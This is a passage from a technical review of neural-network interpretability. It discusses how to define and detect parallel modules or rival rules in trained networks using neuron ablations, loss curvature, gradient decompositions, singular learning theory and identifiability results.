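| Removed | Remaining score | Training input (a = 2, b = 3) | Conflict (a = 2, b = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a + b | 5 | −1 |
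| Neuron p | (2a + b)/3 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| Neuron q | (a + 2b)/3 | 2.67 | −1.33 |
| Everything that depends on a | b | 3 | −3 |
| Everything that depends on b | a | 2 | 2 |

Removing a neuron leaves a different mixture of the two rules. To remove one rule and keep the other, the analyst must use combinations of neurons. (2q − p)/3 recovers a, and (2p − q)/3 recovers b.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) search for such combinations. They apply a linear map to a layer's activations so that one block of the new coordinates serves task A, another serves task B and a third holds the remainder. The strictest version only sorts the neurons into blocks, a looser one allows rotations, and the loosest allows any reversible linear map that does not distort the space too much. They test for double dissociation, a standard from neuropsychology.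 Deleting A's block should impair task A but not task B, and deleting B's block should do the reverse.

The researchers tried this on recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, using an index that rises with selective damage and falls with collateral damage. In networks with tanh neurons, which earlier researchers had considered non-modular, removing sets of neurons gave a score of 0.00 for two unrelated tasks. The score was 0.37 with rotations and 0.47 with general linear maps, so the tasks were separable, but not by removing sets of neurons.

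In an image model, Saha and colleagues also separated content from style, and the resulting content subspace favoured shape over texture. But they tested this by retrieving similar images, not by removing a subspace and checking the model's answers. A separate subspace for texture shows that the model represents texture, but not that it uses texture to classify. The method also needs labels, either for the tasks or for pairs of inputs that share content but not style. Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that a network has separate parts. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which distributed networks without separable components produce double dissociations.

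The same idea applies to weights. A network's weights form a point in weight space, which has one axis per weight, and a part of the network can be any vector in that space. In the example, the weights that turn a and b into p and q are (1, 2, 2, 1), the sum of (1, 0, 2, 0), which carries rule A, and (0, 2, 0, 1), which carries rule B. Subtracting A's vector leaves p = 2b and q = b, so the score becomes b. In a larger network, a rule's vector might have a nonzero value on every weight, so no mask that keeps or drops whole weights could isolate it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls such vectors parameter components. If each rule has a subspace of weight space, one can measure the rules' independence by the curvature of the loss when the weights move in both subspaces at once.

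The problem with this freedom is that many sets of vectors add up to the same weights. The vectors (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) also sum to (1, 2, 2, 1), but they correspond to the neurons p and q, not to the rules. Choosing between the two decompositions requires a further criterion, and researchers disagree about whether any criterion can single out one true decomposition.

### Data that keep cues apart

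Whether individual neurons separate two cues depends partly on the training data. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when this separation occurs in a simple network that encodes variables and then reconstructs them. Its neurons cannot have negative activity, and it uses as little energy as possible, measured by squared activities and squared weights. They call the result modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

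Since activity cannot be negative, each neuron needs a constant bias that offsets its lowest input, and a bigger bias uses more energy. For example, suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. Two separate neurons with weights of 1 need a bias of 1 each, which uses 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy. A single neuron that adds the variables needs a bias of 2 if both can be −1 at once, which uses 2² = 4 units, so separate neurons are more efficient. If the variables are never that low together and their lowest sum is −1.2, the mixed neuron uses only 1.2² = 1.44 units, less than the two separate neurons.

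For two variables s₁ and s₂ with averages of zero, the best network is modular if every mixture with weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²,

where min is the lowest value in the data and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product.

Suppose shape and texture are each +1 or −1 and always agree, as in the two-rule example. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the left side is −2 and the right side is 2, so the condition fails and the most efficient network mixes the cues. If we add a few pictures of each kind of conflict, the left side becomes 4 − 2c, where c is the correlation between the cues. This exceeds 2 whenever c is below 1. In this idealised setting, even rare conflicts are enough to separate the cues, because whether a combination occurs matters more than how often it does.

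Dorrell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in nonlinear networks. Deleting extreme combinations of variables from the data made neurons mix the variables much more than did adding correlations that left those combinations in place. The theory covers how neurons store variables, not whether a classifier contains two mechanisms, and variables may still have separable directions when neurons mix them. But training data with no conflicts between rival rules allows those rules to form, and the theory suggests that such data also makes them hard to find by looking at neurons.

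Ordinary training can mix the wiring for even unrelated tasks. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four functions, each of a different input. Without noise, or with noise of constant size, the wiring mixed all four. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity produced four separate channels, but the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

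### A working definition

A definition of parallel modules has to apply to neurons, weights and directions alike, and to exclude duplicates. The one below is a synthesis of the approaches above, and none of the researchers proposes it in this form. Let A and B be two parts of a network, and let R be the machinery outside them, which stays on in every test. A and B are parallel modules if they meet four conditions:

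1. **Each is nearly sufficient on training inputs.** With only A and R on, the network performs almost as well as the full network, and the same is true with only B and R on.
2. **Each can be removed while the other keeps working.** Deleting all of A, including anything it shares with B, leaves a network that still gives B's answers, and vice versa. Deleting both destroys the trained behaviour, so R is not doing the job alone.
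3. **They diverge on some possible inputs.** At least one realistic input gets different answers from A and B.
4. **Neither splits further by the same test.** Neither A nor B divides into two smaller parts that meet the other three conditions.

Spare copies of one rule don't count as modules because they never diverge, and specialists and stages don't count because none is sufficient alone. In the example with mixed neurons, p and q are each sufficient, either can be removed, and they favour different classes in the conflict. They don't count only because they can be split further. The contribution of q is (2a + b)/3, which splits into 2a/3 and b/3, each of which gives the right class on every training picture.

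Among other things, the definition leaves open what "nearly sufficient" means. With rule A alone, the two-rule network keeps its 100% accuracy, but its loss is about 19 times that of the full network, so rule A would fail a strict limit on loss. Accuracy is also an imperfect test. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a decomposition can preserve overall performance while changing the network's behaviour near the boundaries between classes.

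The definition also depends on which inputs count as possible. If any arrangement of pixels counts, almost any two mechanisms will give different outputs on some input, even two slightly different copies of a shape detector. But if only ordinary photographs count, a shape detector and a texture detector may always give the same output. The useful range is the inputs the network could plausibly receive in use, though people can reasonably disagree about which inputs those are.

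### Hard cases

**Shared early layers.** Shape and texture detectors might both depend on the same edge detectors. The edge detectors then belong to R, and the two rules are parallel modules only beyond the point where they branch. In the extreme case, the shared layers compute both a and b, and only one output weight for each is separate. The definition still holds, but deleting the texture rule's output weight leaves the texture detector intact, and a little more training might reconnect it. Anyone who claims to have found modules should therefore report how much of the network the modules share. The grammar rules of Ahuja and colleagues can count only as modules made of attention heads, because their searches left everything else switched on.

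**Partial overlap.** BERT's better rule for comparing sentences depends on the shortcut's attention heads, but not the reverse, so the pair fails the second condition in one direction. Csordás and colleagues measure overlap in two ways:

IoU = shared weights / weights used by either part

IoMin = shared weights / weights used by the smaller part

If one part lies wholly inside another, IoMin is 1 even when IoU is small. Neither measure is conclusive, because a few shared weights may be essential and many may be unimportant. The performance one part loses when the other is removed is the better guide. A loss of one percentage point hardly matters and a loss of forty clearly does, but any threshold between them is a convention.

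Suppose a network has hundreds of small heuristics, ten of which apply to any given input, and any one of those ten is enough to answer it. No single heuristic is sufficient across the whole training set, so none is a module. But if a coin toss assigns each heuristic to one of two groups, the chance that a given group has none of the ten that apply to an input is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Both groups are therefore nearly sufficient, and they may well give different answers on unusual inputs. With three random groups, each would miss about 1.7% of inputs, and with four, each would miss about 5.6%. If the tolerance is 2%, the groups in a two-way or three-way split count as modules, but those in a four-way split don't. The number of modules then depends on the tolerance and on how the heuristics were grouped, and the groups need not follow any rule that a person could describe.

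There is no natural point at which a list of exceptions to a rule becomes a second module. Suppose a network forms English past tenses by adding "-ed" to most verbs and storing a list of irregular ones. If irregular verbs are rare in training, the rule alone is nearly sufficient but the list alone is not, so they are not parallel modules. If the list grows to include regular verbs too, until it covers almost every verb in the training data, it becomes a rival to the rule. Both then give the right answers in training, but they diverge on a new verb because the list has no entry for it.

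## Independent modules and the curvature of the loss

The second condition of the working definition requires a change to the weights that removes one rule while the other keeps working. In *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, Vaintrob and Rimsky (2023) looked for such changes using the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. With labelled data for each rule, they could damage one rule and largely spare the other. They also reported isolating a module without labels, but in a much simpler network, and they published only a sketch of that method.

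### Steep and flat directions

The loss gives every point in weight space a height. Training moves the network downhill, towards the bottom of a valley. After a small change Δ to the trained weights θ, the loss is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the slope at θ and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero, so the last term determines how fast the loss rises.

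The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. If an eigenvalue is 10, moving the weights by 0.1 along its eigenvector raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. If the eigenvalue is 0, the direction is flat, and the same move leaves the loss unchanged to this approximation.

The loss of a trained network is nearly flat in most directions in weight space. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that the Hessian's eigenvalues form a bulk near zero, with some outliers. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces this pattern to a nearby, highly symmetric version of the same problem, in which many eigenvalues are exactly zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural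 Networks* (2026) studies a three-layer image classifier whose weight space has 410,880 dimensions. A simplified linear model predicts only 900 directions of high curvature, and the classifier's top 5,000 eigenvectors cover about 95% of those, which leaves about 400,000 directions with almost no curvature.

Vaintrob and Rimsky reasoned that if a rule depends on certain weights, disturbing those weights should raise the loss on inputs that need the rule. The directions in which that loss rises steeply should therefore identify the weights the rule uses. They considered two modules independent if their steep directions don't overlap, and took a direction that is steep for both as a sign that the modules share some computation.

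### Digits and patterns

To test this, they needed a network with two rules. They generated random 6 × 6 black-and-white patterns, randomly gave each one a label from 0 to 9, and enlarged them to 28 × 28 pixels, the size of standard handwritten-digit images. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a pattern with the same label, so a network could classify it from either one.

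A convolutional network trained only on these averaged images was about 95% accurate on them. It also scored over 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone, where guessing would score about 10%, so it had evidently learned something about both cues.

These scores do not show that either rule is nearly sufficient on the training inputs, which is the first condition of the working definition. A pure digit differs from the training inputs in that one cue is missing and the other has twice its usual contrast, and either difference could change the score.

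For their main experiments, Vaintrob and Rimsky used a version of the network with additional training that made it highly accurate on both pure sets as well. They did this to get a clearer signal, and judged from some quick observations that the original network behaved similarly. But training on the pure sets rewards a network for solving each task without the other cue, so the additional training may have created some of the independence that the experiments found.

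### Breaking one rule and keeping the other

The supervised method uses the pure digits and pure patterns as labelled probes. To break the pattern rule, Vaintrob and Rimsky:

1. computed the Hessian of the loss on pure digits and kept its top eigenvectors, the steepest directions for the digit rule;
2. took a top eigenvector v of the Hessian on pure patterns;
3. subtracted the part of v that lay within the digit rule's steep directions;
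4. moved the weights along what remained.

In symbols, the change to the weights is

Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v,

where the rows of V are the top eigenvectors for the rule to keep, I is the identity matrix and t sets how far the weights move. Suppose a network has two weights, the rule to keep is steep along (1, 0), and the rule to break is steep along (0.6, 0.8). The formula leaves (0, 0.8), a direction that damages the second rule while the first stays roughly as it was. If both rules were steep along (1, 0), nothing would remain, and this method could not break one without the other.

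The method could break either rule while keeping the other. After the change, the loss was highest on the pure set for the rule to be broken and lowest on the pure set for the rule to be kept. The loss on the mixed images was in between, so breaking one rule made the network somewhat worse at the training task. The order was reversed for accuracy.

This is good evidence that the two rules depend on different directions in weight space, although Vaintrob and Rimsky verified independence only for the top eigenvectors. They also made the stronger claim that the change damages every part of the unwanted rule by a comparable amount, and so should leave no hidden remnant to act on unusual inputs, but they deferred the technical argument to a later post. Their graphs cover the two pure sets and the mixed set, but not images that combine a digit with another class's pattern, where a remnant of the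 broken rule would be easiest to see.

They also tried a semi-supervised version in which they knew only the pattern rule. They broke that rule to reach the digit rule, using a simplified form of the unsupervised method described below. This worked reasonably well, but not as well as having labels for both rules.

### Two rules and one steep direction

Without labels, an analyst has only the training loss. Vaintrob and Rimsky wrote that computing the loss's steepest directions and sorting them into two sets, one for each rule, does not work. They promised to explain why in a later instalment. The two-rule example suggests a reason, but the derivation here is an illustration, not their argument.

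The example assumes that the network adds the two rules' scores. Vaintrob defends a similar view in a later post, *Logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*. A classifier's score is the logarithm of the odds it gives to an answer. If two forecasters are well calibrated and have independent information, the best way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds, which means adding the logarithms. Rule A's score of 2 corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1 and rule B's score of 3 to odds of 20 to 1, so together they give about 148 to 1. Vaintrob stresses that this is not a law but a rough description that fits some circuits, including those in the digit-and-pattern classifier.

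As before, α and β scale the two rules, and both equal 1 in the trained network. On a training picture of the positive class, the score is

z = 2α + 3β.

Negative pictures are the mirror image and have the same loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)). The second derivative of this loss with respect to z is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The Hessian with respect to α and β is therefore

H = p(1 − p) × (2, 3)ᵀ(2, 3).

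The product on the right is a 2 × 2 matrix with 4 and 9 on its diagonal and 6 in the other two entries. It has rank one, so it has only one curved direction, (2, 3). Moving in that direction strengthens or weakens both rules together. The perpendicular direction, (3, −2), is flat.

Pictures that contain only one cue would give a different result:

| Pictures | Score | Steep direction (α, β) | Curvature | Flat direction |
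|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 2α + 3β | (2, 3) | 0.086 | (3, −2) |
| Shape only | 2α | (1, 0) | 0.42 | (0, 1) |
| Texture only | 3β | (0, 1) | 0.41 | (1, 0) |

Each pure set identifies one rule exactly, so in the supervised formula V is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), and setting t to −1 deletes the texture rule. Knowing just one rule is almost as useful here. Subtracting the part of the mixed direction (2, 3) that lies along the known shape direction leaves (0, 3), which is the texture rule.

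The flat direction matters more than the steep one for behaviour outside the training distribution. The table lists points along the flat direction, from one end to the other. The last column gives the score when the cues conflict, with a = +2 and b = −3.

| α | β | Rules that support the right answer in training | Training score | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | Texture | 5 | −5 |
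| 1 | 1 | Both | 5 | −1 |
| 1.25 | 0.83 | Both | 5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | Shape | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | −1 | Shape, with texture opposed | 5 | 11 |

The training loss is the same in every row. Moving from the trained network by half of (3, −2) reaches (2.5, 0), where the texture rule is gone. Moving the other way reaches a network that uses only texture. These are the two single-rule networks from the first section. A small step, raising α by a quarter and lowering β by a sixth, is enough to bring the conflict score to zero.

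The Hessian in the previous example has rank one because both rules contribute the same amounts on every picture, but even when the contributions vary, its curved directions need not correspond to single rules. Suppose the contributions are 2 and 3 on half the pictures, and 3 and 2 on the other half. The Hessian then has two curved directions, which are (1, 1), the total strength of the rules, and (1, −1), the balance between them. The curvature along the second is 25 times smaller than along the first.

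In general, the axes for α and β are eigenvectors of the Hessian only if its off-diagonal entry, the average of p(1 − p) × a(x) × b(x), is zero. When both rules favour the correct class on every training input, a(x) and b(x) always have the same sign, so this average is positive and the eigenvectors mix the two rules. The agreement that causes this mixing also allows both rules to survive training.

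Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use a simpler example of the same geometry. Their loss is (u + v)², so raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

### The sphere search

In Vaintrob and Rimsky's unsupervised method, the "sphere search", a second neural network built on top of the trained one moves its weights out of the valley along certain eigenvectors of the Hessian. This disturbs all the modules, and after a finite distance one fails while the others keep working. The researchers could then examine the failed module by itself. They had tried many other set-ups without success and called the result the biggest surprise of the project.

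They demonstrated the method on modular addition. After 10 units of movement, all four circuits in their picture still formed recognisable circles. After 15 units, one had broken. Moving further damaged it more, and the network eventually settled into another stable configuration.

In the two-rule example, a search that left the trained network along the flat direction would reach a point where β is zero and the texture rule has no effect. The training loss could not be used to identify that point, because it stays the same as the line continues to (4, −1), where the texture rule pushes the output towards the wrong class. But a real network also has weights that detect texture. Once β is zero, changing those weights has no effect on the output, so they become flat directions too, and these new flat directions would show which weights had belonged to the texture rule. Vaintrob and Rimsky extracted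 the broken circuit's signature from its flat directions, which fits this account. The search would still have to find the direction that trades one rule for another among all the nearly flat directions, and the three-layer image classifier above has about 400,000 of them.

The demonstration is weak evidence for the larger goal because the circuits in modular addition are near-copies of one algorithm, not rival generalisations. Earlier research had also shown what the circuits look like, which made it easy to recognise that one had broken. In an unfamiliar network, an analyst might see some weights stop mattering without learning what rule they had implemented, or whether they had implemented a complete rule.

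Despite their doubts about large models, the researchers expected the unsupervised method to extend to medium-sized image classifiers, for which they had promising but inconclusive results. They imagined a developer running a reliable, low-compute version throughout training to remove unwanted rules as they appeared, but said they did not believe such a simple safeguard would work.

The promised explanations do not seem to have appeared. Under the original post, one reader asked when the second part was due and another asked whether anyone had published an account of the sphere search, but neither comment has a reply. Vaintrob's post about logits mentions the project in one line and does not describe the search. Other researchers therefore cannot reproduce the unsupervised result from what is public, and it remains a single demonstration.

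The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Vaintrob and Rimsky estimated that the computation needed to find Hessian eigenvectors grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, while the computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The full Hessian of the classifier with 410,880 dimensions has about 169 billion entries. They suggested studying one layer or subsystem at a time, which they had not tried but later researchers have.

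### What the network memorised

Curvature has since proved useful for a related task, separating a network's general abilities from the examples it has memorised. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they used K-FAC to approximate the full curvature matrix with two much smaller ones, averaged over many inputs. One (A) is computed from the activations entering the weight matrix, and the other (G) from the gradients at its output. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from G, defines a component of the weights, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature of the loss along that component. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, K-FAC requires storing about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion.

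The researchers then deleted the components with the lowest curvature from three layers. This reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. The curvature method left 16.1% of memorised historical quotations intact, compared with 60.0% for a supervised method trained on examples of memorised text. Logical reasoning scores stayed at 95–106% of their original level, but arithmetic scores fell to 66–74%.

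In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, the same approach reduced the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model now gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images. It therefore appears to have already learned a usable general rule, which the memorised labels had overridden.

The method is not fully unsupervised, because Merullo and colleagues needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, although not to compute the components. A simpler decomposition that uses the weights without the curvature performed almost as well in the 7-billion-weight model, but did worse in a smaller language model and in the image classifier.

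The method works because it averages over many inputs. A mechanism used on most inputs adds to the curvature in the same direction, while each memorised example has its own direction and contributes little to the average. Parallel modules don't differ in this way, because both act on every training input. In the two-rule example, both rules share the single steep direction, and deleting the flat direction would leave a fixed blend of the two rules.

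Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested how much the choice of data matters. They trained an image classifier on a standard set of photographs with 10% of the labels changed, then computed the Fisher information, which is closely related to the Hessian and measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to each change in the weights. The top directions across the whole network mainly carried the true classification task when they used only correctly labelled images for this computation, but mixed true and memorised labels when they used a sample of the full training set. This resembles the contrast between pure and mixed pictures in the two-rule example and shows that the problem arises in practice.

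The mixing varied by layer. The first layer showed some separation with either dataset. In a layer near the end, the separation was clear with the clean data but weaker with the full set. An analyst might therefore learn more from single layers than from the whole network, but would need a way to tell which layers to trust.

Another of their experiments is closer to a case of rival generalisations. Small transformers were given input–output pairs from a hidden linear task and had to predict the next output. They first learned to infer tasks they had never seen, and later came to rely on memorised versions of the limited set of training tasks. Both strategies fit the training tasks but give different predictions on new ones. Keeping only the top Fisher directions of one layer made predictions on the memorised tasks worse but improved those on new tasks, closing about half the gap to the best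 earlier stage of training. The general strategy may have survived beside the memorised one, or the edit may have just undone some of the overfitting. The same edit to an attention layer made both kinds of prediction worse, and the researchers needed held-out tasks to tell the helpful edit from the harmful one.

### Parts that act on different inputs

Other methods use the gradient of the loss on individual inputs instead of its average curvature. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the network's output on one input and its output on another chosen at random. They repeat this for many pairs and search for a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct any one gradient.

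This method requires no labels, and it worked well on small networks with known parts. In one network with ten inputs, the directions matched the ten separate computations, and the coefficients recovered from them correlated with the true ones (r² = 0.92). For one block of a small language model that writes children's stories, 100 directions left a reconstruction error of 40%, though many of them had a recognisable role, such as completing "Once upon a time".

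The method can separate these parts because different parts are active on different inputs. In the two-rule example, however, both rules are active on every training picture, so every gradient points along (2, 3). One direction is enough to reconstruct all the gradients, so the method would return the two rules as one part.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to activations. They discarded directions that had no effect on the next layer, linked the remaining features by how strongly they influenced each other, and divided the resulting graph into modules. This helped isolate relevant features in modular addition and a small image classifier, but brought no substantial improvement in two language models.

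### Singular learning theory

The Hessian describes the loss only very near the trained weights. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same outputs, centres on a broader measure called the local learning coefficient, λ (Wang and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning*). The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. If several solutions fit the data equally well, the theory predicts that Bayesian learning will favour the one with the lowest λ, which leaves the most freedom to vary the weights.

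Wang and Murfet used this to influence which of two rules a network learned. They trained transformers to recognise properly nested brackets, but left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore fit the training data by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Wang and Murfet measured how individual training examples affected λ for each rule, then added more of the examples that made the nesting rule less favourable. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted sequences fell from 0.310 to 0.004. A second set of examples moved training towards the nesting rule and raised the average to 0.497, though λ did not change as they had intended.

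Both rules classify every added example identically, so ordinary training data can influence the choice between rules. But the rules were in separate networks, and the researchers needed examples of both kinds of network to measure the effect. λ also does not count the rules within one network. In the two-rule example, considering only α and β, λ is ½ both at (1, 1), where there are two rules, and at (2.5, 0), where there is one.

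A related measure, susceptibility, describes how each component of a network would respond if one kind of training example became more common. *Structural Inference* (2025) used it to identify a circuit that continues repeated sequences in a small language model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 780,000 tokens in context and, without labels, found 510 interpretable clusters, including sentence openings and the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. The clusters group tokens that a model predicts for similar reasons. Two rival rules that act on the same tokens would contribute to the same clusters, so the clustering would not separate them.

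Ji and colleagues come closest to measuring how two parts interact. They studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a language model with 144 attention heads and processing layers, at 154 points during training. They identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on the model, then compared it with the geometry of the loss. Changes in a component's curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal importance, although much of that correlation reflected a trend across the whole model.

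They also changed pairs of components together. If K measures how far the model's predictions move, the interaction between components a and b is

K(both changed) − K(only a changed) − K(only b changed).

The curvature of the loss can be used to estimate this quantity, and in Pythia-1B the estimates tracked the effect of removing two components at once. In the two-rule example, the interaction is positive because removing both rules does more damage than the two separate removals combined. The curvature estimate has the right sign but is much too small, because removing a rule moves the weights far from where the curvature was accurate. It predicts a change of 0.08 when both rules are removed, but the actual change is 0.65.

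A search for pairs with large positive interactions could be run without guessing the rules, but it would need candidate parts to pair. In Pythia-1B the candidates were the model's ready-made components, so a rule spread across many of them would not appear as a single candidate. The search would also flag two copies of the same rule as readily as two rival rules, since both kinds of pair are redundant on the training data.

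## Why the training data do not fix a single decomposition

The curvature of the training loss does not separate rival rules on its own. Whether more data or a better algorithm could do so is a question of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data, so that enough data would single out the true setting. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to interpretability, where identifiability means that only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the standards for a valid explanation. If several incompatible explanations meet them, more evidence of the same kind will not settle the choice.

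### From training data to parts

Three gaps separate a network's training behaviour from a list of its rules:

1. Behaviour on training inputs does not fix the rule the network applies elsewhere.
2. The network's function, meaning its output for every possible input, does not fix the mechanism that computes it.
3. The mechanism does not fix how to cut it into parts.

In the two-rule example, all strengths α and β with 2α + 3β = 5 give the same training scores but different scores when the cues conflict. An analyst with access to the weights can in principle tell these possibilities apart, because they can run the network on any input. But the weights do not indicate which inputs to run. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. An analyst who drew images at random would almost never see a digit, let alone a digit with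 another class's texture.

The gap between function and mechanism appears in very small networks. Suppose one network squares x, squares y and adds the results. Another squares x + y and x − y, and adds half of each. Both compute x² + y², since

½(x + y)² + ½(x − y)² = x² + y².

Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, worked out when such ambiguities disappear. If the two neurons cube their inputs instead, the function determines the weights for almost all choices of weights, apart from the order of the neurons and a rescaling of each one. For deeper networks whose layers never get wider, they prove under mild conditions that, again ignoring order and scale, only finitely many sets of weights compute the same function. They also cite related results for ReLU networks.

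The exceptions include networks in which two neurons receive the same combination of inputs. The sums 2x³ + 3x³ and x³ + 4x³ are the same function, so the function does not determine how the total coefficient is split between the two neurons. Randomly chosen weights almost never produce such copies, but training can come close, as in the dropout networks of Lange and colleagues, which contained many near-copies.

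Anyone who has the weights already knows which of these networks they have, so only the last gap remains for them. That gap appeared in the earlier example with weights (1, 2, 2, 1), which an analyst can split by neuron or by rule.

### An impossibility theorem

Disentanglement, a similar problem, is the attempt to recover the hidden factors behind a set of data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can do this from the data alone without assumptions about both the method and the data.

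The theorem assumes that two or more statistically independent factors, z = (z₁, z₂, …), generate the observations. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although nearly everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Someone who sees only the observations cannot tell whether z or f(z) generated them, and a representation that separates the components of one mixes the components of the other.

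The proof is easiest to follow for two independent factors that both have a standard normal distribution. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45° gives two new factors, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The cloud has the same shape as before, but each new factor mixes both old ones. For other distributions, the proof takes four steps:

1. Convert each factor to its percentile, which is uniformly distributed.
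2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution.
3. Rotate or reflect the result, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo the first two steps.

This restores the original distribution but leaves the factors mixed, and there are infinitely many suitable matrices.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six leading methods. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They leave open the possibility that the task is feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable assumption could exploit.

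In a trained network, a method that looks only at one layer's activations is in much the same position as someone who sees only the observations. The same activations fit many sets of axes, so the method needs an assumption, such as sparsity, to prefer one. An analyst with the whole network, however, can use the weights to trace how each activation arises from the input and how later layers use it, and can overwrite any activation to see what changes. A rotation would also disturb a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. The theorem therefore does not prove that unsupervised decomposition of a network with known weights is impossible.

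The theorem also assumes independent factors, although the researchers expect a similar result without that assumption. Rival rules are far from independent on the training data, which makes the problem harder than the one in the theorem. In the two-rule example, the pair (a, b) is always (2, 3) or (−2, −3), so no statistic of these values can distinguish two rules from a single variable that determines both.

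### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Some positive results assume sparsity. Suppose each activation is a combination of at most k features from a known list, or dictionary. *Position* (2025), which calls for more consistent features, cites a classical condition under which only one such combination is possible: any 2k features in the dictionary must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. When the dictionary is unknown, the conditions are stricter. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that sparse autoencoders can recover the true features under extreme sparsity if the directions of every two features are at least 90° apart.

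Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define near-identifiability without assuming that there are true features. A sparse autoencoder is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, with unlimited data, would learn almost the same features and activate them on the same inputs. They prove that this holds under several conditions: the autoencoder must reconstruct the activations accurately, the features active on any two inputs must be close to perpendicular, and the features must occur in varied enough combinations. In particular, no two features may always occur together.

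On synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions, the best version was highly consistent between runs, with an overlap of 0.997 between the sets of active features. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the most consistent version tested reached 0.631.

Rival rules such as shape and texture break the co-occurrence condition if each has its own feature, because both features are active on every training picture. If the autoencoder merges them into one feature, the condition can hold, and every run may then find the same merged feature. Identifiability in this sense means that the runs agree, so it does not guarantee that they separate the rules.

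For weights, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* relies on four criteria. The components must add up to the network's weights, and each should be simple. On any one input, as few as possible should matter, and the rest should be removable in any combination. Earlier versions of the approach recovered known mechanisms in toy models. The paper describes components that meet all four criteria as strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, with the caveat, in a footnote, that this assumes such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

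### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested how far the usual standards of interpretability narrow the choice. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

They searched in two directions. In one, they ran each circuit as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

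In the other direction, they began with two logical formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which copy a group's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. A match passes if the network's output changes as the formula's output would under the same swap. They found 159 minimal mappings that passed every test, including some for each formula.

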